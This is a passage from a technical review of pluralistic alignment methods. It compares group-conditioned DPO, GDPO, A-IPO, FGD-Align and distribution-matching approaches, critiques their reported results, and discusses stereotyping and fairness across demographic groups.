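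Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, adapted the module for groups that don't want to hand over their data. Each group trains a copy on its own answers and sends only the updated parameters to a server. The server averages them, giving more weight to groups with more data, and sends the result back. In a test on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, the module was trained on 60% of the groups, and its alignment with the remaining groups was about 4% better than that of a centrally trained module.

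Srewa and colleagues also report 46% faster convergence, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180. But each federated round has six passes of local training, compared with one per group in the central version. That makes about 3,800 passes per group, over three times as many, so the method saves rounds of communication but not computation. Their fairness index barely changed, but it is too insensitive to show much. It would still be 0.99 out of 1 if half the groups scored 0.55 and half 0.45. The method also isn't fully private, since the researchers note that attackers may be able to infer sensitive information from shared weights.

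### Inferring what the user wants

The other designs need someone to specify each user's group. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this with Adaptive Intent-driven Preference Optimization (A-IPO), which infers the user's intent from the prompt. A language model breaks the prompt into smaller questions, and the system retrieves related text from Wikipedia and checks it for accuracy. A classifier trained on labelled intents then predicts the intent $I$, which becomes an input to the model being trained.

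A-IPO also adds a bonus for answers that resemble the intent. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

$$\sigma\big(\Delta_I + \lambda\,[\mathrm{sim}(y_w,I)-\mathrm{sim}(y_l,I)]\big)$$

where $\Delta_I$ is the DPO margin given the intent, sim measures resemblance and λ sets the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues prove that the bonus increases the total margin when the chosen answer is closer to the intent. But this follows directly from adding a positive number. Only $\Delta_I$ depends on the language model's probabilities, and with the bonus included, a smaller $\Delta_I$ is enough to predict the same label.

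For the main experiments, they trained two small, older models. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answer was better than the test set's own reference answer. The win rates were:

| Test set and model | Base model | DPO | GDPO | A-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-PREF, GPT2-Large | 43.3% | 58.6% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| REAL-PREF, Pythia-2.8B | 29.7% | 31.9% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, GPT2-Large | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
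| GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, Pythia-2.8B | 25.4% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 47.4% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 24.8 points is over the base model. The gains over GDPO, the best competing method, are 2.1 to 6.3 points. The test sets have only 731 and 496 questions, so each of these differences has a standard error of roughly 3 points, and only the largest clearly exceeds chance. Inferring the intent seemed to matter. When the researchers gave GPT2-Large the same average intent for every REAL-PREF prompt, its win rate fell to 58.4%, about the same as DPO's. Removing only the bonus reduced the win rate to 62.1%.

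Neither dataset contains annotator groups. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and both answers for REAL-PREF, and people then checked them. The dataset covers 231 intents in areas such as religion, food and health. GlobalOpinionQA-Ext uses only the US survey results and marks the most common American answer as preferred, so it rewards agreement with a national majority.

REAL-PREF also leaves out the hardest case, in which a prompt contains no clue to the user's preferences. GPT-4 was instructed to include such clues in each prompt, and the classifier identified the intent 92% of the time. If a religious user and a secular one each wrote only "I'm struggling with a loss", A-IPO would infer the same intent for both, so their opposite labels would still cancel out.

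### Why FGD-Align doesn't adapt to groups

In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also present their method as pluralistic and say it better preserves minority preferences. The "group" in the method's full name, Fuzzy Group Decision-Making, is the panel of annotators who judged a pair. The model receives no information about which group an annotator or user belongs to.

The method turns each judgment into a range. "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8, centred on 0.7, and "A is clearly better" becomes 0.8 to 1, centred on 0.9. It combines the annotators' ranges for each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and gives more weight to criteria on which they agree. The result is a single strength μ between 0 and 1, which enters the loss as a soft label:

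$$-\mu\log\sigma(m)-(1-\mu)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is the average loss of pooled DPO with μ in place of $p$, the share of annotators who prefer A. Opposite labels still cancel. Pan and colleagues intend this, because they want the model to give both answers similar probabilities when annotators disagree strongly.

Their way of combining judgments can even reduce a minority's influence. It ranks annotators by how close they are to the consensus and gives most of the weight to those in the middle of the ranking. With four annotators and the paper's settings, the one furthest from the consensus gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%. If three annotators say that A is clearly better and one says the same of B, μ is about 0.84, while a plain average would be 0.70.

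The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with real annotators for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and four language models as annotators for a third dataset. The table shows accuracy on pairs where annotators agreed, and how far predictions were from 50% on average where they disagreed:

| Dataset | Measure | Untuned model | DPO | FGD-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Accuracy | 72.5% | 79.5% | 90.0% |
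| MultiPref | Distance from 50% | 8.0 points | 10.0 points | 7.9 points |
| HelpSteer2 | Accuracy | 89.0% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Distance from 50% | 9.8 points | 11.7 points | 7.8 points |
| Model annotators | Accuracy | 71.0% | 78.5% | 90.0% |
| Model annotators | Distance from 50% | 12.4 points | 17.6 points | 12.2 points |

FGD-Align learned the agreed preferences without becoming more confident about the disputed ones. On MultiPref, however, its predictions for disputed preferences were hardly closer to 50% than the untuned model's. 50% is also a poor target if annotators split 70–30, because a model that correctly predicted 70% would score worse than one that predicted 50%. The method is reasonable for noisy or ambiguous labels, but it gives religious and secular users the same answer.

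### What each design costs

| Design | Storage | Data for each group | A new group | Someone in several groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | One model | A name | Add its name | List the attributes |
| Prompt with DPO | One model | Labelled pairs | Add its name, with uncertain results | List the attributes |
| Separate adapters | One model and an adapter per group | Thousands of pairs | Train a new adapter | Choose one adapter or train another |
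| Preference module | One model and one module | 15 to 20 examples | Supply examples | Use that person's own answers |
| Inferred intent | One model and a classifier | Labelled examples of each intent | Add and label new intents | Depends on clues in the prompt |

The preference module needs the least data for each new group, but only after training on hundreds of questions answered by other groups. Other methods infer the groups from the labels, so nobody has to specify them.

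People who belong to several groups are a particular problem for adapters. The 13 groups that Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used come from five attributes (party, gender, education, income and marital status), which make 108 combinations. If each combination had its own adapter, at 0.8% of the size of the weights it modifies, the adapters together would take up most of the space that those weights do. Lack of data would be a problem before storage was. The Pew survey on electric vehicles had 5,101 respondents, or about 47 per combination on average, so many combinations would fall short of the researchers' requirement of more than 30 respondents per question.

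Wu and Bodhwani suggest using information from larger groups to stabilise estimates for small ones, and testing models on combinations they haven't seen. The preference module can also treat one person as a group. Zhao, Dang and Grover gave it 12 of a person's survey answers and had it predict another 18. It did better than the other methods across 15 topics. This is closer to personalisation than to group adaptation, and it avoids guessing a person's views from their demographics.

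### Stereotypes

A model that knows only a group's name may respond with a stereotype. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which giving a model a persona brought out stereotypes and toxic language or made its reasoning worse. In one example from Zhao, Dang and Grover, Llama2-13B-chat exaggerated a single answer when told which group it was answering for, instead of reproducing the group's range of views.

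Inferring a user's group can be worse, because the user hasn't chosen to disclose it. In one of A-IPO's examples, the question is which drink probably caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease. The language model is instructed to look for religious and cultural clues in names, and the sample output for this example includes "Muslim". A later instruction is not to assert someone's religion from a name alone and to put medical evidence first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that faulty inferences could amplify stereotypes, and they ask developers to be transparent and respect users' choices.

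The usual reply is to use evidence of what group members actually think. Their real answers are better than a model's associations, but training on only the most common answer can still produce a stereotype, because a group that splits 55–45 then looks unanimous. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues also trained their adapters only on questions for which the most common answers of the groups being compared were not all the same. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes prompting the model to write several perspectives for each group, using attributes relevant to the question.

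Wu and Bodhwani suggest two checks for any of these designs. A developer can rephrase the group's description to see whether the wording changes the model's answers, and can include questions on which the groups agree. If the model's answers to those questions differ between groups, the differences don't reflect real disagreement.

### Group preferences that conflict with safety rules

Some groups may prefer answers that are false, abusive or dangerous, and a method that adapts faithfully would learn those preferences too. Zhao, Dang and Grover acknowledge that their module could reproduce harmful preferences, and that someone could misuse tailored answers to persuade a group's members. They leave the remedy to future work. Srewa and colleagues describe the problem of balancing diverse values against ethical limits as largely unaddressed.

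One possible reply is to adapt only when every candidate answer is acceptable, as with the grief prompt. With a preference module, a developer could discard unsafe candidates first and use the module to rank the rest. An adapter changes how the model writes, so the developer would have to check its finished answers. Both approaches need a shared definition of "unsafe", but annotators dispute that too, as the MultiPref disagreements over safety refusals show. A fixed rule would settle such cases in favour of one side, regardless of the user's group.

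## The view that a model should reproduce a group's range of opinion

A model can adapt to every group and still leave out the people who disagree with most of their own group. Yao and colleagues used survey questions for training, including one about taking part in political and social campaigns. The most common answer, "Have not done and would never do", came from 39% of respondents. The others had taken part recently or long ago, thought they might one day, or gave no opinion. A model that always gave the most common answer would misreport the views of the other 61%.

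Supporters of reproducing a group's full range of opinion extend the argument against pooling. If training shouldn't turn a 70–30 split between groups into odds of thousands to one, they argue, it shouldn't do that to a split within a group either. They want a model's answers to a repeated question to vary in the same proportions as the group's views, which is distributional pluralism with that group as the reference population. GDPO is designed to achieve this with preference pairs.

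### Beliefs first, then answers

GDPO splits the writing of an answer into two steps. Given a prompt $x$, the model first predicts a belief $b$, such as "Very bad job", and then writes an answer $y$ that expresses it:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{b} p_\theta(b\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid b,x)$$

The first factor determines how often each view appears, and the second determines how the model puts it into words. Each factor has its own term in the loss:

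$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,p^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(b\mid x)}_{\text{belief calibration}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w\mid b)-\hat r(y_l\mid b)\big)}_{\text{preference within a belief}}$$

Here $p^*$ gives the share of the group that holds each belief. Developers can calculate these shares from data or set them by hand for reasons such as fairness. The calibration term is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the shares. To compute it, Yao and colleagues sorted 373 survey answers into six classes, gave each class its own token, and compared the model's probabilities for the six tokens with the group's distribution.

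The preference term is the group-conditioned DPO loss with a belief $b$ in place of the group, so opposite labels don't cancel. The chosen answer expresses $b$, and the rejected answer expresses a different belief. When $b$ is "Very bad job", an answer calling a policy a failure is therefore always the chosen one, however few people hold that belief.

GDPO requires a little more computation than DPO. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, one pass through the data took 15.5 minutes with GDPO and 13.3 minutes with DPO.

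### The question about the European Union

One of the test questions asks how people rate the European Union's response to climate change. In the survey data, 56% chose "Somewhat good job", 24% "Somewhat bad job", 8% "Very bad job" and 6% "Very good job", and the other 6% gave no opinion.

Yao and colleagues print one answer from each version of GPT-2 Large. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the model answered "Somewhat good job". The DPO model answered "About right", which wasn't one of the options. The GDPO model answered "Very bad job" and called the EU's climate policies "a complete failure".

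They present the last answer as evidence that GDPO represents minorities. It shows that a model trained with GDPO can give the minority view, but a single answer can't show how often the model does so. A model that matched the group exactly would answer "Somewhat good job" 56% of the time and "Very bad job" 8% of the time, so its most common answer would be the one the supervised model gave.

### Measuring the match

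The opinion experiments used synthetic preference pairs from 469 GlobalOpinionQA questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on smaller sets of pairs and Pythia-2.8B on larger ones, with up to 176,905 training pairs for the United States. They set β to 0.1.

They measured the match with the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's belief probabilities $P$ and the group's shares $Q$:

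$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The distance is zero when the distributions are identical. When they don't overlap at all, it is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.83 with natural ones. Yao and colleagues don't give the base. The EU question shows what different distances mean:

| Model's behaviour on the EU question | Natural logs | Base-2 logs |
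|---|---|---|
| Moves 5 points from "Somewhat good" to "Very bad" | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Moves 10 points from "Somewhat good" to "Very bad" | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gives "Somewhat good" 90% of the time, others in proportion | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Always gives "Somewhat good" | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The average distances on the test sets were:

| Country and model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
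| United States, Pythia | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, Pythia | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, Pythia | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |
| United States, GPT-2 | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| Pakistan, GPT-2 | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| South Africa, GPT-2 | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |

GDPO has the lowest distance in every row. With Pythia on the US questions, its error is about the size of the five-point shift in the EU example. Training the supervised model with DPO made the match worse every time.

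The paper also reports distances of 0.53 to 0.55 for GPT-4o, a far more capable model, but this comparison is unfair. The researchers ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where a model gives only its single most likely answer. They also gave it only five randomly chosen example answers to other questions, which contain little information about how opinion is divided within a country.

Yao and colleagues also tracked margins separately for pairs expressing the most and least common beliefs. The majority's margins rose and the minority's fell under DPO, while both rose under GDPO. However, GDPO's preference term supplies the belief as an input, so the rise in the minority's margins shows only that the model got better at identifying which answer fits the minority belief when given that belief. The model may not adopt the belief any more often.

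### Why supervised fine-tuning beats DPO here

Supervised fine-tuning increases the log-probability of the chosen answers. With enough data, its loss is lowest when the model states each belief as often as it appears in those answers. The researchers sampled the chosen answers in proportion to national opinion, so perfect supervised training would already have reproduced the country's views.

DPO then learns the same proportions a second time. Let $p_i$ be the share holding belief $i$, and suppose that the rejected answer is equally likely to express any of the other beliefs. In pairs that compare beliefs $i$ and $j$, belief $i$ is then the chosen one a fraction $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of the time. This is exactly a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\ln p_i$. If the reference model already matches the group, the best DPO model gives

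$$\pi(i)\;\propto\;p_i\cdot p_i^{1/\beta}=p_i^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

On the EU question, 56% against 24% is a ratio of 2.3 to 1. In the limit, DPO at β = 0.1 raises this ratio to the 11th power, or about 11,000 to 1. Even at β = 1 it would be 5.4 to 1. Training may stop well short of these limits, but any progress towards them takes the model further from the group's distribution. A developer who wants proportional answers from such data would do better to stop after supervised fine-tuning than to add DPO at any β.

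### What each term contributes

Yao and colleagues also trained models with each of GDPO's two terms alone to separate their effects. The calibration term alone closed much of the gap between the model and the group, while the preference term alone did little to improve calibration. They plot these results as curves but don't report the numbers.

The calibration term has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning because it uses the whole distribution at every step. A supervised model sees one sampled belief at a time, so it has to learn how common each belief is from repetition. The supervised runs also lasted 40 epochs, long enough for a model to start memorising individual examples.

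The preference term should make the written answer fit the predicted belief. On the US questions, 58% of Pythia's answers expressed the predicted belief after GDPO, as rated by GPT-4o, compared with 47% after supervised fine-tuning or DPO. But the comparison of individual terms measured only Jensen-Shannon distance, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the preference term. Calibration followed by more supervised training might have worked as well.

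The 58% score also limits what the low distances show, because the researchers measured distance on the belief token, whereas users read the answer that follows. If four in ten answers don't express the belief in their token, a model's tokens could match national opinion almost perfectly while its answers give a quite different mix of views. Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself, since GPT-4o's own answers scored only 55%.

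The second experiment used real text, Amazon reviews of 692 films. The belief was a rating from one to five stars, and the model had to write a review to match it. GDPO again had the lowest distance and the best agreement between belief and text for both models. Real data is noisy, though. In one of the paper's examples, a one-star review of a documentary complains that the disc skips. A model that matched the ratings exactly would reproduce low ratings caused by faulty discs as well as those from customers who disliked the film.

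### What GDPO needs from its data

GDPO is easiest to use when the data already contains explicit beliefs, as surveys and star ratings do. For ordinary preference pairs, which don't state beliefs, Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them with a language model, and they tried this on 300 examples from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o wrote statements that could explain each choice, and GPT-4 grouped them into 23 beliefs, including "Do not promote illegal, harmful, or unethical activities." An annotator who preferred the more helpful reply to a question about robbing a casino would count as disagreeing with that belief. Copying the annotators' proportions would then make the model help with such requests some of the time, so the researchers suggest setting the distribution by hand for safety topics, which would leave the developer to choose whose disagreement the model reproduces.

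The six classes fit even survey answers only roughly. They are supposed to run from least to most agreement, but "Keep troops in Iraq" is in the fifth class and "Remove its troops" is in the third. "Next 10 years" shares the top class with "Very good job".

The test was also limited in scale, as it used GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, which are small and old, and needed a separate model for each country. GPT-3.5 wrote dozens of dialogues for every survey question, and the paper doesn't say whether all the dialogues for a question were kept together in either the training or the test data. If they weren't, a model could do well by memorising each question's answer distribution.

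### Matching distributions without preference pairs

Later work tests distribution matching on new questions and mostly does without preference pairs. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of more than 90 tasks with varied answers, such as one person's survey responses or random draws from a set of numbers. Each training example has a description followed by several answers from the same source in random order, and the loss covers only the answers. The model sees only the description before predicting the first answer, so it minimises the loss by giving each possible answer a probability that matches how common it is. It can then use earlier answers to adjust its predictions for later ones. Training lasts one epoch because imitating samples tends to give accurate probabilities only until the model starts to memorise them.

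The researchers applied this to three pretrained models, meaning models trained only to predict text, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compared them with the original pretrained versions and with the instruction-tuned versions, which the models' makers had trained to follow instructions and chat. They kept GlobalOpinionQA out of training, and the divergences on it were:

| Model | Spectrum Tuning | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
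|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.163 |

These figures are Jensen-Shannon divergences, which are the squares of the distances that Yao and colleagues report. GDPO's distance of 0.068 would be a divergence of roughly 0.005, but that model had been trained on opinion data from the country it was tested on.

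Instruction tuning causes most of the damage in the table, and Spectrum Tuning's gain over the pretrained model is modest. Across all seven test datasets and three models, it improved the match in 10 cases, made no significant difference in 10 and made it worse in one. It did make the models easier to use, since the tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers when given only a description, compared with about half for the pretrained ones.

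The tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the single best chat reply may fundamentally conflict with matching a distribution, in which case developers may need a different model for each.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses something close to GDPO's calibration term alone. He trained Llama-3.2-1B to match the share of respondents choosing each option in OpinionQA and measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move along the scale of options and how far. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't trained on. Using the true answers to pick the best sampling temperature for each question gave 0.11. Training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others. Some of the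 largest gains were on questions about trust after training on politics or COVID.

Open-ended answers were much harder to match. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people for short answers, Jo measured the share of probability that would have to move to match the panel. Training reduced this share only from about 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions. For a fifth of those questions, none of the model's answers matched any of the panel's. This training also made jokes stop before the punchline and about a third of short stories break off early. The OpinionQA training left free-form answers intact but lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model is tiny, so larger models may be less affected.

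A developer can also try to match a distribution without training on opinion data. *Demographic Pluralism* combines perspectives that a language model writes for different demographic groups. On GlobalOpinionQA and a second benchmark, its Jensen-Shannon figures were 8.4% to 26.4% lower than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models trained on different communities' text.

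### Matching vote shares without stated beliefs

Most preference datasets contain annotators' votes between answers but no survey of their beliefs. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a "pairwise calibrated" set of reward functions, with weights that add up to one. This means that for each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The method requires several votes per pair but no record of who cast them.

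If 70% of annotators prefer A, a single reward function that ranks A first in effect predicts 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Three equally weighted functions, two of which favour A, predict 67% and reduce the error to 0.001. The same few functions must do this on every pair at once, which is difficult. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. They also prove that finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add functions one at a time, training each to correct the remaining error.

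With Llama-3-8B as the base, two to four reward functions were enough on four datasets to achieve a lower error than any single ranking could. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can also predict a 70% preference for A, so beating a single ranking is not hard. The comparison still makes sense because a model trained hard on that reward would nearly always give A. The researchers checked that the functions ranked sampled answers differently, but they didn't train a language model for each function. Two of the datasets were MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where much of the disagreement is about length, so the functions may reflect different preferences about length more than different values.

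Pairwise vote shares also don't determine how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but B is the favourite of nobody in the first and of half the people in the second. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that no method using only pairwise votes can always give each answer in proportion to the people who rank it first. GDPO avoids this problem because the survey records which option each person picked.

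Kim and colleagues set a weaker goal. Their method works out which population shares are consistent with the votes, then guarantees each answer a probability of at least some fraction of the share of people whose favourite it is. It also limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting preferences. Annotators have much less reason to exaggerate under a proportional rule than under one that maximises a single score, where a group that grows from 49% to 51% goes from getting nothing to getting everything.

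### When sampling gives someone an arbitrary answer

Matching a group's shares of opinion exactly amounts to picking a person at random and giving everyone that person's favourite answer, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Someone who asks a question once gets an answer drawn without regard to who they are or what they need. Wu and Bodhwani note that matching a population doesn't guarantee a suitable answer for any particular user.

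The EU question shows that sampling answers in proportion to a group's views can satisfy fewer people than always giving the most common answer. Suppose users hold the surveyed views in the surveyed proportions, and each wants an answer that agrees with their own. A model that always gives "Somewhat good job" satisfies 56% of them. One that samples in proportion satisfies 38%, because the sampled answer must match the user's view. With sampling, people who think the EU has done a very bad job have an 8% chance of hearing their view instead of none, while the largest group's chance falls from 100% to 56%.

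*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. In the earlier example, proportional sampling would give the offensive answer 90% of the time, including to the people it offends.

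Sampling from people's first choices also ignores their second choices, so an answer that everyone finds acceptable but nobody ranks first would never appear. Borda count tends to favour such compromises.

These objections are much weaker when one person sees many answers and benefits from variety, as when simulating a survey or choosing among 20 story ideas. Halpern and colleagues consider sampling especially valuable for creative work and recommendations, where it stops a model from giving millions of people the same few answers. Suggestions then vary more across the public, though each user may get a slightly less popular one.

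For contested or sensitive issues, the same researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. A calibrated model could still give a neutral answer by reporting that most people surveyed thought the EU had done a somewhat good job and that 8% thought it had done a very bad one. The user would then learn about the minority view, which they would see only by chance if the model drew one belief and argued for it.

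Reporting the share of people who hold each view wouldn't help with the grief prompt, since a bereaved person has no use for survey results. Sampling would give a religious user the secular answer most of the time and some secular users the spiritual one. A model trained with GDPO could also switch between the two during a conversation, because it predicts a new belief for each prompt. Keeping each user on one of Halpern and colleagues' reward functions would make the answers consistent, but the function would still be assigned at random unless the user chose it. The model could instead ask whether faith matters to the user, which would take one more message.

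## Whether group training works, and which groups gain

Training on a group's preferences works only if it moves the model's answers toward the group's, including on questions the model has never seen. In the most direct test, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues built adapters for 13 US groups using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B). They adapted each model to every group in three ways: naming the group in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. That gave 156 adapted models to compare with the four originals.

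### From survey answers to preference pairs

The researchers kept 1,330 OpinionQA questions, trained on 1,065 of them and held back 265 for testing. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the conversational versions and the replies for each option, and the researchers threw out any reply that refused or hedged.

In one question, Pew asked people whether they had reduced their work hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans, so the chosen reply argued for yes in the Democratic pairs and for no in the Republican pairs. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model only on the chosen replies, while DPO, with β at 0.1, also used the rejected ones.

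Training used only questions that divided the groups, so party adapters had about twice as many pairs as gender adapters. Within an attribute, every group trained on the same questions and the same number of pairs, so training set size can't explain any larger gain for Democrats than for Republicans. It could explain a larger gain for party adapters than for gender adapters, which is why the researchers compare groups only within an attribute.

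### What mode match measures

Mode match is the share of test questions on which a model's preferred answer is the group's most common one. To find the preferred answer, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the prewritten replies for each option, adjust for length, and take the option with the highest result. The model doesn't write its own replies in this test, so even a model with high mode match might give real users different answers.

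The measure also ignores the size of a group's majority. A question that splits a group 51–49 counts as much as one that splits it 95–5, although in the first case the group has hardly any shared view to match.

Mode match averaged 39.8% across all groups and models before adaptation. It rose to 40.9% with prompting, 44.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 47.1% with DPO. DPO gained more than supervised fine-tuning in 83% of the 52 combinations of model and group. But the groups agree on many of the test questions, so a model could improve its score by learning what Americans in general think.

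### The steering test

To rule that out, Zhao and colleagues looked only at test questions on which two groups had different most common answers. They measured how often a model picked the answer of the group it was adapted to, and how often it picked the other group's. The third column of figures is the remainder:

| Method | Own group's answer | Other group's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
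| Base model | 29.1% | 29.1% | 41.8% |
| Prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% | 41.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 31.4% |

The base model has the same score in the first two columns because it isn't adapted to either group. Under DPO, the own-group score rose by 11.5 points while the other group's fell by 1.1, so the adapters must have learned something specific to their groups. If training had only made a model favour popular opinions, whoever holds them, both scores would have risen. Most of the DPO gain replaced answers that neither group favoured. Supervised fine-tuning slightly raised the other group's score too, which suggests that a little of its gain was general.

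The difference between the first two columns was statistically significant in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and attribute under DPO, 12 under supervised fine-tuning and four under prompting. The differences were by far the largest for party, at 26.8 points under DPO, compared with 7.2 for marital status. For middle-income and previously married people, the difference was about four points, which could be chance.

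On questions that divide two groups, the DPO model prefers its own group's most common answer only 40.6% of the time and the other group's nearly 30% of the time. This is well short of steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully takes a group's perspective.

The prompting result shows less than it seems to, because the persona only told the model that the user had a certain attribute, such as a political leaning, and never asked it to answer as a member of the group. A model could reasonably ignore the user's attribute when giving its own opinion. The researchers treat the result as a lower bound on what a label alone can do.

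### Other tests on new questions

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, gave the model a more explicit prompt, asking it to adopt the perspective of a person with a given attribute and choose from the listed options. They also used OpinionQA and counted an answer as correct if it was the group's most common one. No survey question appeared in both the training and test data.

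Their best method had the model reason in writing before it answered. Training gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (the "group" in that name is a batch of sampled answers). The accuracies were:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no training | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Supervised training on answers | 67.7% | 69.4% |
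| Supervised training on synthetic reasoning | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 72.3% | 70.2% |

GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 66.3% without training. So a small model trained on survey answers can predict groups' opinions better than a large one that relies on what it already associates with them. With Llama, reinforcement learning needed only 25–30% of the training examples to match the other methods.

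Its lead over ordinary supervised training is less certain, because the 9,000 or so test items come from only about 150 survey questions, each asked about some 60 groups. Qwen's 0.8-point advantage is therefore equivalent to about one question, and Llama's 4.6-point advantage to about seven.

These accuracies aren't comparable with the 40.6% in the steering test, because they include questions on which all groups agree. A model that ignored the group's name and always gave the most common American answer would get those right. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan don't report results for disputed questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from steering. One of their examples does show steering. When asked about government help for people in need, the trained Llama chose more assistance when answering as a liberal and less when answering as a conservative.

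The model's answer can't always be inferred from its reasoning. The researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the reasoning without the group's name and asked it to infer the answer. Claude was right 79.1% of the time before the model was trained and 70.3% after reinforcement learning. In a second dataset, where the perspective is a moral value instead of a group, the researchers read 20 of the failures and found that the reasoning had weighed both sides. They see this as a pluralistic habit, but it still leaves users with explanations that often don't support the conclusion.

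Models can also be steered to match a group's whole distribution of opinion. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on the distribution of each group's answers reduced the distance between models' predictions and people's answers by 32–46% compared with the best other methods. The improvement extended to groups, survey waves and survey families not used in training.

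The largest shift comes from training on groups with sharply opposed views. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used 719 Pew questions on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats took one position and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans took the opposite one. They reduced every question to two options and trained one model to match each group. Before training, the model gave the liberal position on 82% of the held-out questions and the conservative position on the other 18%, so it matched the two groups 50% of the time on average. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 93%. Two options and large majorities make this an easy test, but the result suggests that some of the 13 adapters did badly because their groups' most common answers had only a slight lead over the alternatives.

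### Which groups gained

Every group's mode match improved under DPO in the experiment with 13 groups. On every attribute, however, the best- and worst-served groups ended up further apart than they began. The table gives averages over the four models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Attribute | Gap before | Gap after DPO | Best served after DPO | Worst served after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
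| Party | 5.6 | 11.7 | Democrats, 53.4% | Republicans, 41.7% |
| Gender | 1.8 | 4.6 | Women, 48.2% | Men, 43.6% |
| Education | 2.1 | 2.9 | Some college, 48.4% | High school or less, 45.5% |
| Income | 0.8 | 3.2 | Low, 49.4% | High, 46.2% |
| Marital status | 0.4 | 4.2 | Never married, 49.1% | Married or partnered, 44.9% |

The base models fitted Democrats better than Republicans, and training widened the gap, with Democrats gaining 12.9 points and Republicans 6.8. The base models also fitted men slightly better than women, but training reversed that order, with women gaining 9.2 points and men 2.8.

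Zhao and colleagues resampled the test questions 1,000 times to see whether the differences in gain could be due to chance. The 95% intervals excluded zero for party (1.3 to 11.4 points), gender (2.5 to 9.9) and never-married versus married people (0.1 to 6.7). They included zero for every comparison by education or income.

There is good evidence that women gained more than men, but the interval doesn't quite show that the gender gap widened. Men started 1.8 points ahead, so women had to gain about 3.6 points more than men to end with a larger lead than men had at the start. The interval includes smaller differences than that, so a wider gap is only the most likely reading.

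The intervals also cover only the choice of test questions. Each adapter was trained once, with one random seed, and a second run might have given different results. The best available check is agreement between models. Democrats gained more than Republicans, and women more than men, in all four models, while never-married people gained more than married people in three.

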